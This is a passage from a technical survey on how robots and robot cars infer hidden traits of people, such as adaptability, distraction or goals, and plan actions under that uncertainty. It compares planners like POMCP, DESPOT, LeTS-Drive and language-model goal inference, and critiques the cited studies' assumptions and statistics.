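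The robot treats α, the probability that the person switches, as a hidden state with five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If it begins with equal belief in each, its average estimate is 0.5. One refusal to switch lowers the estimate to 0.25, and a second to 0.17. With a simulated person who never adapts, the robot gives in after two steps.

A robot can misread a person if it assumes the wrong length of memory. In a pilot study with 30 people, the model assumed that people remember only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping plans, like two pedestrians who sidestep the same way. When the person went back to their original plan, the robot took this as a sign that they were adapting. The researchers found that a memory of three steps described people well.

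In the main experiment, 69 people did the table task online. With the adaptive robot, which used this model, 57% eventually followed the robot's better plan, compared with 26% with a robot that first learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that always kept to its own plan. The researchers excluded anyone who preferred the robot's plan from the start, so these percentages cover only people who initially disagreed with it.

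Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested a similar model on a real robot arm with 51 people. Participants used a joystick to guide the arm to one of two bottles, and the researchers counted whichever bottle the person had not chosen as the better one. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people went to the better bottle in the last of three trials. With a robot that always complied, 15 of 17 kept their original choice throughout.

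Participants trusted the adaptive robot more than one that ignored their wishes, and trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive and compliant robots. The researchers warned only the participants using the adaptive or compliant robot that it might not follow their inputs, so surprise may explain some of the distrust of the robot that ignored people.

Adaptability does not seem to be a very stable trait. In a follow-up to the table experiment, 58 people carried the table and then passed the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own plan with the table, 79% insisted again, but those who had adapted split evenly between insisting and adapting. Behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second. Some people who insisted said they had learned from the table task that the robot would give way.

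Another 43 people repeated the table task itself. Those who had insisted on their own plan trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched to its plan the second time. Drivers could learn to hold their speed if a robot car backs off whenever they do so.

### Whether such behaviour is irrational

Kwon and colleagues call people's cautious choices irrational, while Zhu and colleagues argue that much behaviour of this kind is rational given the person's limits. Çelikok and colleagues state the general position, known as *computational rationality*, that people who seem irrational are acting rationally given their own beliefs and constraints. For example, returning to the room would waste time for someone with a perfect memory, but it is the best plan for the forgetful person in the maze, who would otherwise have to guess.

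Any behaviour is optimal for some combination of beliefs, limits and goals, so calling it rational explains little unless the proposed limit also predicts something else. The chess budgets meet this condition because they grow with the time available. The inference that *Lunar Lander* players believed in slow physics has less support, because nobody knows what they really believed.

Prospect theory describes behaviour that is less clearly irrational. Taking the certain $100 over a gamble that pays $4 more on average is no mistake if certainty is worth more than $4 to you. Treating an 80% chance as 60% after someone has told you the odds is harder to defend. Both can lead to the same choice, so the choice alone does not show whether the person was irrational.

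The cause of a person's behaviour matters more to a robot than the label for it, because the cause determines what will help. A turn signal may correct a driver's false belief about the merge, but it won't change the mind of a driver who dislikes giving way. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated assistant that could remind a person of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them what to do. It rarely interrupted people with good memories and gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones. The most forgetful would have forgotten a reminder almost at once, so it told them which way to go.

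### The price of richer models

Noisy rationality has one parameter, β. Adding prospect theory brings the total to six: β, a, b, λ and two values of c. If the robot car considered five values of each, it would have to update its belief over 15,625 combinations instead of five. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit, mistaking accidental features of the sample for features of the person. Their robot must also know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. Their user studies involved only single choices, but merging involves a sequence of choices.

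A few seconds of driving give these models very little data. Reddy and colleagues used 45 rounds per player to fit a seven-parameter model of the game's physics, and they say that larger models would need better ways to rule out false explanations. Zhu and colleagues' filter needed 45 actions to reduce its error by 90%, even though it had only one unknown parameter and a correct memory model. If a driver makes one decision every half second, as in Tian and colleagues' planner, 45 decisions take more than 20 seconds.

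Richer models also slow planning, because the robot has to predict the person's behaviour separately for each value of the latent state. Zhu and colleagues avoided some of this work by computing the behaviour for all 11 forgetting rates in advance. In the table task, three steps of memory and five levels of adaptability already produced 3,670 states, and the number grows exponentially with memory length.

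A robot car could learn most of the parameters from many drivers beforehand and estimate only one or two during the merge. Kwon and colleagues fitted their models to groups in this way. But a group average can poorly predict what an individual will do, as in the earlier example of drivers who either always yield or never do.

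## Choosing an action before time runs out

Each hidden state in a robot's model of a human adds possible futures for the robot to consider, and traffic keeps moving while it plans. Cai and Hsu allow their planner 0.3 seconds per decision, during which a car at 12 metres per second travels 3.6 metres. Tian and colleagues' planner has even less time and must also reject plans whose computed risk is too high.

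Suppose the robot car looks eight steps ahead. At each step it can speed up, hold its speed or slow down, and it can tell apart ten responses from the driver. Each step then multiplies the number of possible futures by 30, so the complete tree has 30⁸ branches, or about 656 billion. A computer that checked a million branches a second would need more than a week. If the car ignored what it might observe along the way and compared only fixed sequences of actions, it would have 3⁸, or 6,561, to choose from.

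The complete tree is larger because it covers what to do after every possible response. The value of a belief b is

V(b) = max_a [R(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′)]

Here R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a, the sum is over every observation o, and b′ is the updated belief after a and o. Since V(b′) also includes a maximum over actions, the robot chooses an action again after each observation.

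### Searching a sample of the tree

*Belief-tree search* explores only part of this tree, by simulating encounters one after another. The planner draws a latent state from its belief, for example "distracted". It picks an action, such as edging in, draws the driver's response from the human model, and simulates both cars' movement. It repeats this with further actions until it reaches a situation not yet in the tree, then estimates the remaining reward with a quick simulation that uses a simple driving rule. The planner adds up the rewards, updates the visit counts and average rewards along the path it took, and starts again with a new draw. At the deadline, the robot takes whichever first action has the highest estimated reward.

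This procedure updates beliefs without applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. In the worked update, the robot car began with a 0.2 belief that the driver was distracted. Of 100 simulated drivers, about 80 are attentive and 20 distracted. About 24 of the attentive drivers and 18 of the distracted ones keep their speed, so 18 of the 42 drivers who reach that branch, or 43%, are distracted. This matches the calculated belief.

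POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, draws a fresh latent state for every simulation. To avoid wasting simulations on bad actions, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(b, a) + c · √(ln N(b) / N(b, a))

where Q is the average reward so far, N counts visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

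DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree) instead draws K *scenarios*. Each scenario is an initial state plus a list of random numbers that determines every later chance event. The tree still branches on every action, but only on observations that occur in at least one scenario. With K = 64, the tree in the example has at most 6,561 × 64 branches, about 420,000. DESPOT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief. It explores the action with the highest upper bound and the observation where the bounds leave the most uncertainty, and it can stop early once the bounds at the root nearly meet.

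The search tests every action on the same K sampled futures, so no action can look better merely because it drew luckier ones. But a small set can miss rare dangers. If the robot car assigns a 1% probability to the driver being distracted, there is a 53% chance that none of 64 sampled futures includes a distracted driver. The search would then find no danger in merging, even though 1% is more than twice the collision risk that Cai and Hsu's penalties would justify. POMCP can also miss the distracted driver early on, but it keeps sampling new futures.

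Positions and speeds also vary continuously, so two simulations almost never produce identical observations, and every simulation would open a new branch. Cai and Hsu round the observations so that similar futures share a branch.

### What an anytime planner guarantees

POMCP and DESPOT are anytime planners, so the robot can interrupt them and still have an action to take, though not necessarily a good one. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, compared four planners on a grid where a robot has to discover which of two gates is open. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, before discounting and small penalties for each step. HyP-DESPOT is a version of DESPOT that runs many simulations in parallel, and VOPP is the researchers' own planner. The table gives average scores over 200 runs.

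| Planning time per step | POMCP | DESPOT | HyP-DESPOT | VOPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | −2.1 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 0.05 s | −2.0 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 10.7 |
| 0.1 s | −1.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| 1 s | −0.5 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 11.9 |

DESPOT needed most of a second to become useful, and POMCP still performed poorly after a full second. In a harder task with 625 possible actions, POMCP averaged −588 points with 0.01 seconds per step and 6.7 points with one second. At 0.01 seconds, POMCP has little chance to identify the bad actions.

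More search time usually helps, but a few misleading simulations can make a planner abandon a good action for a worse one. More search also can't correct a wrong model of the human. If the robot car models every driver as attentive, searching longer only makes it more confident that merging is safe.

### Plans that cannot branch

An open-loop plan fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, while a closed-loop plan lets later actions depend on what the robot sees. The merge example shows what the robot loses by planning open-loop. Going first is again worth 2, giving way 1 and a collision −10. An attentive driver makes room if the robot car goes, but a distracted driver hits it. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the driver being distracted, going is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. Waiting a moment first doesn't change this if the plan already commits the car to going afterwards,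 so the best open-loop plan is to give way, which is worth 1.

A closed-loop plan can wait and go only if the driver slows. In the worked update, the driver slows 58% of the time, which lowers the estimated probability that the driver is distracted to about 0.03 and makes going worth about 1.59. If the driver doesn't slow, the car gives way. The whole plan is worth 1.34, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 0.34.

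Many robots make open-loop plans but replan at every step. They react to new observations but plan as if they won't get any more. In the example, a car that plans this way would yield immediately and never see whether the driver was about to slow.

Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, propose a compromise in which the plan branches once. The robot makes a single plan up to a *branching time*, when it expects to know the other person's intent, and a separate plan for each possible intent after that. It chooses all these plans together to minimise the expected cost. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian in the road can slow a little now so that it can still pass on either side.

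To estimate the branching time, the robot predicts how its belief would develop under each intent and finds when it would be nearly certain in every case. The researchers tested this in simulations of the pedestrian and of a highway overtaking manoeuvre, with the other road users starting from 70 positions. A planner that planned only for the most likely intent failed significantly more often than the branching planner, which failed less than 1% of the time. A planner that planned as if the intent would never become clear was about as safe as the branching planner but braked more than necessary. Assuming certainty after one step also led to worse driving than estimating the branching time.

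The simulated people acted according to the same game model that the planner used, with one of two intents already on the robot's list. Peters and colleagues don't report solving times, but they note that the amount of computation generally grows with the cube of the total size of the plans.

### LeTS-Drive: learning where to search

Human drivers consider only a few possible futures before changing lanes, partly because they know from experience which ones matter. Cai and Hsu's planner, LeTS-Drive (Learning from Tree Search for Driving), gets similar guidance from two neural networks. Both take simplified overhead images of the road and nearby traffic at the current moment and three earlier ones. The *policy network* assigns a probability to each of nine actions, which combine a lane choice with speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. The *value network* estimates the total future reward.

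LeTS-Drive builds on HyP-DESPOT. At each belief b, it explores the action with the highest value of

u(b, a) + c · π(a | x) · √(N(b) / (N(b, a) + 1))

Here u is the upper bound, π is the policy network's probability given the recent history x, and c sets the weight of π. This probability dominates at first and matters less as visits accumulate. At the edge of the tree, the value network's estimate replaces further search. With nine actions at each step, stopping three steps earlier makes the tree 729 times smaller.

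A bad estimate could mislead the search, so the planner clips every estimate to between DESPOT's lower and upper bounds. Without clipping, LeTS-Drive became too optimistic and had more near misses throughout training.

Cai and Hsu prove that the search converges to the best plan for its K scenarios. With high probability, that plan falls short of the optimum under the robot's model of traffic by at most an amount proportional to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many scenarios. The proof relies on the search periodically ignoring the policy network, so a bad network can delay convergence but not prevent it. The guarantee doesn't cover the action available after 0.3 seconds, because the proof assumes unlimited planning time.

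The networks learn from the planner's decisions. In the simplest version, they train once on recordings of HyP-DESPOT. (Cai and Hsu call this version "open-loop", referring to how learning feeds into planning, not to a fixed sequence of actions.) In the other two versions, the improved planner keeps generating new training data. One trains the policy network to copy the planner's choices, and the other trains it by reinforcement learning, using rewards from the simulator.

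The training took about 20 hours in a simulation of Meskel Square in Addis Ababa with 110 vehicles and pedestrians. Cai and Hsu then tested the planners with new crowds on the same map, and on maps of a Shanghai intersection and a Singapore highway. They counted a near miss whenever a collision was less than 0.33 seconds away.

| Planner | Near misses, same map (% of steps) | Speed, same map (m/s) | Near misses, new maps (% of steps) | Speed, new maps (m/s) |
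|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyP-DESPOT, no learning | 1.00 | 3.53 | 0.81 | 3.57 |
| Networks trained once | 0.85 | 3.16 | 0.57 | 3.09 |
| Continual training, copying the planner | 0.57 | 2.74 | 0.49 | 2.74 |
| Continual training, reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 3.00 | 0.52 | 3.03 |

Both continually trained planners also earned about 4,000 more reward per run than HyP-DESPOT on the original map, roughly two-fifths of the penalty for one collision at 3 metres per second. Some of the safety gain comes from driving more slowly. The planner with the fewest near misses cut them by 43% per time step, but only about 27% per metre travelled.

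The networks did worse without the search. The best policy network, which was trained to copy the planner, roughly matched HyP-DESPOT. The one trained by reinforcement learning on the planner's experience drove too aggressively by itself, and adding search raised its reward by about 36,000. A network trained by reinforcement learning without a planner drove too cautiously.

These results support combining search with learning, but the test conditions were favourable. The simulator moved other road users with the same traffic model that the planner used to predict attentive road users, and no human drove any of the cars. Cai and Hsu acknowledge that large errors in the planner's model could also distort the values it learns.

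### Better human models or more simulations

If a human model takes four times as long to run, a sampling planner fits a quarter as many simulations into the same deadline, and the random error in its averages doubles. Suppose that 73% of drivers would yield to the robot car. With 400 simulations of an accurate model, the planner's estimate of that share is typically off by about two percentage points, and with 100 simulations by about four. With a faster model that assumes drivers always keep their speed, the estimate would be zero no matter how many simulations the planner ran. After the merge, when the driver does keep a steady speed, the faster model is good enough.

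*Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot car that switches between three models of a human driver as the situation changes. In the first, the driver keeps a constant velocity. In the second, the driver plans their own best route while assuming that the robot keeps a constant velocity. In the third, the driver responds as well as possible to the robot's actual plan, as in the leader-follower model. Planning takes about twice as long with the second model as with the first, and about four times as long with the third.

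The robot scores each model by the reward it expects to earn at the current step minus λ · T, where T is the planning time and λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of time. Planning with all three models to compare them would use up the time the robot is trying to save. It therefore estimates how another model would change its next action and how much reward that change would add. When considering the best model, it uses the driver's most recent action in place of that model's prediction. It switches up directly to the best model in case there is an emergency, but switches down one model at a time.

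In one test, the robot car had to merge into a gap that was too small unless the other driver made room. Only the third model predicted that the driver would make room once the robot car began to turn in. The switching robot used that model for the merge and went back to faster ones afterwards. Over 30 starting positions, it got nearly as much reward as a robot that always used the third model, while doing much less computation. A higher λ saved more computing time but delayed the switch, and the late merge lowered the reward.

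The tests used simulated drivers. The method also assumes that a model that needs more computation is more accurate. This assumption fails if the driver behind the robot car is distracted, because the constant-velocity model is then accurate and the third model wrongly predicts that the driver will yield.

Another approach is to train a fast copy of an accurate model. In *VOiLA*, Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first trained diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise, to simulate how a four-legged robot moves and what it senses. They then trained smaller networks to produce the same samples in one step. This increased the movement model's speed from about 8,200 samples per second to 860,000, enough to simulate roughly 107,000 eight-step futures per second instead of 1,000. The copy's samples differed from the original's by about 15% of a standard deviation for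 movement and 27% for observations.

Using these copies, a real robot planned for 1.5 seconds per step and found a hidden jerry can in all ten trials. The trials involved no people. A fast copy of a human model would have the original's errors about people, plus new errors from the copying.

### Faster planners in 2025 and 2026

VOPP is fast in the earlier table because its parallel simulations don't have to wait for each other. In most tree searches, each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to choose its actions. VOPP instead draws actions at random, with probabilities that follow the same exponential rule as noisy rationality, applied to the robot's own options. This lets it run up to 60,000 simulations at once on a laptop's graphics processor. In the task with 625 actions, VOPP scored higher with 0.05 seconds per step than HyP-DESPOT did with one second.

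In another test of VOPP, a simulated robot crossed a hall of 300 people, each with a hidden trait. They were either curious and likely to approach the robot, or shy and likely to move away. The robot inferred the traits of the six nearest people from whether they came closer, and planned for up to one second per step. It reached the far side in all 250 runs. It headed straight for the exit when people were shy, predicting that they would move aside. Among curious people, it took detours and yelled about 12 times per crossing to make them back off, but still bumped into someone 0.8 times on average.

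*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports much shorter planning times for city driving. Its planner took 9 to 14 milliseconds per decision on a server processor, compared with 259 for HyP-DESPOT and 503 for the single-threaded planner Hi-Drive. Predicting where other road users might go brings the total to 65 milliseconds. The planner handles 64 scenarios, with eight processor cores each working on eight at a time. It chooses among nine two-second manoeuvres and looks eight seconds ahead.

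Much of the speed comes from the *QMDP approximation*, which assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. The scenarios then become separate problems that the processor can solve in parallel. In the merge example, this assumption raises the value of waiting from 1.34 to 1.8, because the calculation treats the driver's state, distracted or not, as known for certain after the wait. If waiting carried a penalty of 0.5, the robot car would wait when it should give way, and it could make the same mistake again at the next step.

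The other road users in each scenario also follow paths fixed in advance, so the planner can consider a driver who happens to slow down, but not one who slows down *because* the robot car edges in. It therefore can't make the prediction that Sripathy and colleagues' merge depended on.

On the hardest set of simulated scenes in which other vehicles react, Vec-QMDP scored 84.2 out of 100, compared with 82.8 for HyP-DESPOT and 83.1 for Hi-Drive. Its score levelled off after about 14 milliseconds of search, even when Jin and colleagues allowed up to 100, so further improvement in these tests would probably have to come from better predictions or fewer simplifying assumptions.

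### Language models that infer a partner's goal

The planners described so far need a list of possible latent states and a model of how a person behaves in each. But nobody can list every meal a person might want to make in a kitchen, so some robots use large language models to suggest goals and rate how well each fits the person's behaviour.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps someone cook. After each human action, a language model proposes likely dishes and scores them against what the person has done and said. The robot then searches a small tree of possible future steps and picks one that suits the likely dishes, or asks a question if it is too unsure.

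In 967 simulated sessions, the robot made 4.9 mistakes per session without asking questions, compared with 13.1 for a small language model that chose actions directly. The robot's top guess about the dish was correct 57.5% of the time, barely above the small model's 56.4%, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as looking ahead or tracking several likely dishes. Asking questions raised the robot's accuracy to between 75% and 79%. The paper reports that the last wrong guess came only 6% to 7% of the way through a session, which doesn't fit with accuracy that low. When the robot had all 30 recipes and a library of ways to make them, it used a conventional classifier to infer the dish, and mistakes fell to 0.12 per session even without questions.

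On a real robot arm, each step took 12 to 14 seconds of computation, even with the small language model and a tree only two steps deep. The real-world test had only three trials, and participants said each action aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise it.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) replaced the human model in Bayes' rule with a language model. A person and a robot built a block structure together, each seeing only their own side of the target. For each of four possible human targets, the language model predicted what the person would do, then rated how well the person's actual moves matched. The robot used these ratings as the probabilities in its belief update. This avoids choosing a reward function or a β, but nothing ensures that the ratings behave like real probabilities.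 The researchers list better-calibrated uncertainty as future work.

Five people tried the robot. They finished in 5.2 steps on average when it inferred their target and in 6.4 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. The robot updated its belief only about twice per task. Mangalindan and colleagues chose a small language model to limit delays, but they don't report how long each inference took. When two language-model planners worked together in simulation, they finished only six of ten structures, so the human partners may have contributed much of the success.

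Robots that infer goals without language models can be slow too. In *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants*, Saborío, Vinci and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot that works out which of two wooden insect shelters a worker is building and fetches the missing parts. Over 20 runs, assembly took 344 seconds on average, and the worker spent 227 of them waiting for parts, including the robot's planning and travel time.

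A cook can wait 12 seconds for a language model to work out what help is needed, but a merge would be over before the first answer arrived. Cai and Hsu's limit for one decision is 0.3 seconds. Bayes' rule needs only a few multiplications to compare a few possible explanations for the steady speed of the driver behind the robot car. A language model might be more useful before the drive, for suggesting explanations that the car's designers had left off the list.

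## Acting to find out what the person is like

An attentive driver and a distracted one may look the same until the robot car starts to merge, so the robot may have to provoke a response to tell them apart. In *active inference*, the robot chooses actions partly to learn from the person's response. In *passive inference*, it chooses actions for other reasons and updates its belief about the person from whatever they do.

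### Measuring what an action would reveal

Planners of this kind usually measure uncertainty by *entropy*:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

With two kinds of driver, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain. The *information gain* of an action is how far the robot expects entropy to fall after taking it:

I(b, a) = H(b) − Σ P(o | b, a) · H(b′)

The sum runs over the responses o that the robot might observe, and b′ is the belief after each one.

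In the worked update, the robot car began with a 0.2 belief that the driver was distracted, which is an entropy of 0.72 bits. Suppose the probabilities in that example describe what happens when the robot car edges towards the next lane. An attentive driver then keeps their speed with probability 0.3, and a distracted one with probability 0.9. The driver has a 58% chance of slowing, which would lower the entropy to 0.22 bits. In the other 42% of cases, the belief in distraction rises to 0.43 and the entropy to 0.99 bits, leaving the robot less sure than before. The entropy after edging over is 0.54 bits on average, so the expected information gain is 0.18 bits.

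Staying in the lane gives the robot no information about the driver if both kinds of driver are equally likely to hold their speed. A firmer nudge, which an attentive driver ignores only one time in ten, provides 0.36 bits, but it also brings the robot car closer to a driver who may not have seen it. Moving can also improve the robot's measurements. In *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), sensor noise depends on the relative positions of the two cars, so one manoeuvre can both provoke a response and give the robot a clearer view of it.

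Information gain doesn't depend on what the robot would do with the answer. With the earlier payoffs for the merge, seeing the driver's response before deciding raised the value of the best plan from 1 to 1.34. If the penalty for a collision were 100 instead of 10, the robot car should give way even after the driver slowed, because a 3% chance that the driver was distracted would still be too high. Nudging would then be useless, but its information gain would still be 0.18 bits.

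### Nudging to test attention

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated car that plans such nudges. At each step, the car looks for the movements that should leave it least uncertain about the person, as measured by entropy, while still scoring well on ordinary aims such as avoiding collisions. The researchers set the balance between these two goals by experiment.

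The robot car predicts the driver's reactions with the leader-follower model, which assumes the driver knows the car's plan. The researchers learned a reward function from demonstrations in a driving simulator, then made a distracted version by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. The distracted driver in this model therefore still knows what the car is about to do but cares less about avoiding a collision. That may predict weak braking well enough, but it doesn't represent a driver who hasn't looked.

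Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The robot car nudged into their lane on a highway, braked in front of them, or inched into an intersection. They also drove near a passive car, which planned only to avoid collisions and updated its belief from what it observed.

Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when people watched the road and 0.34 when they played the game. The active car's estimates were significantly closer to the truth in both conditions. It also acted on these estimates, and with distracted drivers it moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the intersection to make room.

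The statistics probably overstate how certain this result is. The test statistic for the difference between attentive and distracted drivers was 3,080, which is hard to get from eight people unless the analysis treats successive moments of the same drive as separate evidence. The passive car was also a weak comparison, because it kept to its lane on the highway and stood still at the intersection, so drivers had almost nothing to react to. A car that has to merge will provoke reactions even if it doesn't plan to learn from them.

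Sometimes a robot can't learn what a person wants just by watching. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver following a robot car, with both cars starting at 20 metres per second. The robot had to estimate the driver's preferred speed, which was 25 metres per second. After 50 seconds, a passive robot estimated 19.86, because it had never given the driver a chance to show a preference for going faster. An active robot, which alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, estimated 23.56. This test was slightly harder than most because the simulated driver followed a standard car-following formula instead of the robot's own human model.

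### Adding a reward for information

Tian and colleagues compare active inference with a stronger baseline, a passive planner that also has to merge. Both planners hold a belief over the driver's reasoning level k and β, and model the driver with the precomputed quantal level-k policies. They search eight times a second for the best sequence of eight half-second actions.

The search resembles POMCP, but its tree branches only on the robot's actions. Each simulation still samples the driver's responses and updates the belief as it goes, and the planner averages the results of all simulations that used the same actions. This keeps the tree small enough for a laptop to search in an eighth of a second. But the plan is open-loop, meaning its later actions can't depend on how the driver responds, so learning about the driver does little to raise the plan's value.

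To make up for this, the active planner adds a bonus for information to the robot's reward:

r̃(b, a) = r(b, a) + η · I(b, a)

The weight η is proportional to the current entropy and sets how much reward a bit of information is worth. In the two-driver example, entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.22 bits once the driver slows, so η falls by 70%. The robot car's priority then shifts from testing the driver toward completing the merge.

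No fixed rate suits every situation. In the earlier merge, the open-loop plan was worth 0.34 less than the closed-loop one, so making up the difference would take a bonus of about 1.9 per bit. With the larger collision penalty, the bonus should be zero. Making η depend on entropy does not solve this, because entropy measures how uncertain the robot is, not whether the uncertainty matters. The planner still gets a bonus for distinguishing a β of 0.8 from a β of 1.0, which would rarely change what the robot car should do.

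*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) justifies probing by its effect on later driving. In its simulated ramp merge, the robot car speeds up after 0.8 seconds to test whether the other driver will yield. This makes its driving worse in the short term, but the planner predicts that knowing how the other driver responds will improve later driving by more.

In Tian and colleagues' method, the robot plans only four seconds ahead, so it also needs an estimate of what happens afterwards. For each level the driver might have, it uses tables computed before the drive to look up how good the final position is for a robot that reasons one level higher. It then averages these values, weighting each by how probable it considers that level at the end of the simulation. A more accurate belief about the driver's level therefore gives a more accurate estimate of the future.

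### Limiting the risk

A large enough information bonus could make it worthwhile to drive at someone. Tian and colleagues guard against this with a *chance constraint*, which sets a limit on the computed probability of an unsafe outcome:

P(safe at step τ) ≥ 1 − Δ_τ, with Δ₁ + … + Δ₈ ≤ 0.05

A step is unsafe if the outlines of the two cars overlap. Each of the eight steps can have at most a 0.625% chance of being unsafe. The chance that at least one step is unsafe can't be greater than the sum of these chances, so it is at most 5% for the whole plan.

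Before adding an action to the tree, the planner calculates the probability of an overlap for each latent state the driver might have and weights it by the probability of that state. If the total exceeds a limit, the planner discards the action. Suppose that cutting in would certainly hit a distracted driver but never an attentive one. If the planner assigns a 20% probability to distraction, it rules out cutting in. After the driver slows once, that probability falls to 3.4%, still more than five times the limit. If the driver slows again and this is independent evidence, it falls to 0.5%, so the robot car may cut in.

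Under Cai and Hsu's penalties, a long wait could justify a riskier move. Tian and colleagues use a planner that discards any action over a risk limit, whatever its reward. But they also switch off the safety term in the robot's reward function, since the limit is meant to handle safety. Among the actions that remain, the reward function doesn't directly favor a risk of 0.1% over one of 0.6%.

Five percent is a generous limit, since a car that took that much risk at every merge would hit another car in one merge out of 20. The limit also applies only to a single four-second plan, so the total risk over a longer encounter can be higher.

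The check is weaker for later steps than for the first one. In the published algorithm, the planner checks a later action using the belief from whichever simulation first reaches that point in the tree. If the driver yields in that simulation, the action remains available in other simulations where the driver doesn't. Replanning limits the harm because the robot car carries out only the first action of each plan, which the planner checks against its actual belief.

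When every available action breaks the limit, the planner picks the one that exceeds it least. It has to do something, but this means the limit isn't enforced in the most dangerous situations, such as when the robot car is already partly in the lane and the driver speeds up.

Most importantly, the computed risk is accurate only if the human model is. If a driver eases off the pedal while reaching for a phone, this planner treats them as a cautious level-1 driver making room. If 2% of the drivers who ease off have not seen the robot car and would be hit if it cut in, the true risk is 2%. The computed risk could still be well below 0.625%, because the model doesn't include such drivers.

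### Faster merges, but not clearly safer ones

Tian and colleagues compared the active planner with the same planner without the information bonus (the passive planner) and with a leader-follower planner. In one simulated situation, a cautious level-1 driver started level with the robot car. The active planner nudged into the lane, detected the driver's reaction and merged, while the passive planner took longer to gather the same evidence. In another, an aggressive level-2 driver started behind the robot car. The active planner nudged, inferred that the driver would not yield, and quickly gave way. Over 50 simulations of each situation, the active planner had the shortest and most consistent merging times.

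The researchers then ran 100 simulations for each combination of level and β, starting the human's car at a random position within 10 metres of the robot. Both planners that inferred the latent state avoided collisions and deadlocks in more than 95% of runs. The leader-follower planner did reasonably well with level-1 drivers, though its success rate fell as they became noisier. It did noticeably worse with level-2 drivers.

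The passive planner also succeeded more than 95% of the time, so the high success rate can't be due to the information bonus. Active inference added speed, but Tian and colleagues credit the success rate to modelling the driver's level and β and to the chance constraint, which both planners had.

The simulated drivers came from the robot's own family of models, with β values that were on its list, and their latent states never changed during a merge. These tests therefore show that the planner can find the right answer when it is on the list. They are also too small to measure rare failures, since even 100 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

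Ten people drove against the robot car in a simulator, using a pedal to control their car's acceleration. Each person did the side-by-side merge three times with each planner, for 30 merges per planner. Both planners that inferred the latent state were again safer than the leader-follower one. The active planner earned less reward than the others in the first few steps because it was probing, but it then completed the merge more effectively. Each person faced the same situation nine times, so some may have learned what to expect from the robot car, which would make them easier to predict than a stranger on the road.

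*Pride and Prejudice* (2026), which also uses information gain in lane changes, notes that an earlier method probed other drivers' aggressiveness without quantifying the effect of the probing.

### Leading people to a revealing choice

A robot can also learn by bringing about a situation in which people with different goals would do different things. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such situations *critical decision points*. They score each situation s by how much the possible goals disagree about the person's next action:

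M(s) = Σ D(π_i(s), π_j(s)), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

Here π_i(s) gives the probabilities of the person's next actions if they have goal i, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A situation is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. Unlike information gain, M does not depend on the robot's current beliefs, so a robot can sometimes compute it in advance.

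In the main test, a simulated person and robot take turns cooking one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. If the steps so far fit both a salad and a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need, but leaves the next step to the person, who has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan. The robot looks four actions ahead and favours both actions that suit many recipes and actions that lead the person to a choice that helps reveal the dish.

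A dish took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a wrong move. The pair needed 0.7 extra steps with this planner, 7.0 with one that maximised information gain (adapted from Sadigh and colleagues), and 11.0 with one that updated its belief without steering the person. The information-gain planner often chose actions that would change its belief but did not help make the meal. In a demonstration on a real robot, it fetched an onion while the person was making a smoothie.

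Part of the improvement comes from the robot helping while it is still uncertain about the person. The results got worse when Ghose and colleagues removed either the preference for widely useful actions or the search for actions that reveal what the person is like.

The same idea worked against an opponent in a game of hide-and-seek. The seeker robot let the hider see it, which made the hider flee, and then moved out of view. The hider went back to its original route at a point where the next turn would show where it was heading. With real robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average. It took 39 more steps when it explored at random and 24 more when it simply chased the hider.

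One of the researchers played the human in the real-robot demonstrations of both tasks. The method also assumes that people make no mistakes, keep the same goal throughout and take turns with the robot, none of which a robot car can count on in a merge. The car might still use the same principle. It could signal and match its speed to a gap while staying in its own lane, letting an attentive driver choose whether to open or close the gap.

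### Learning about several people at once

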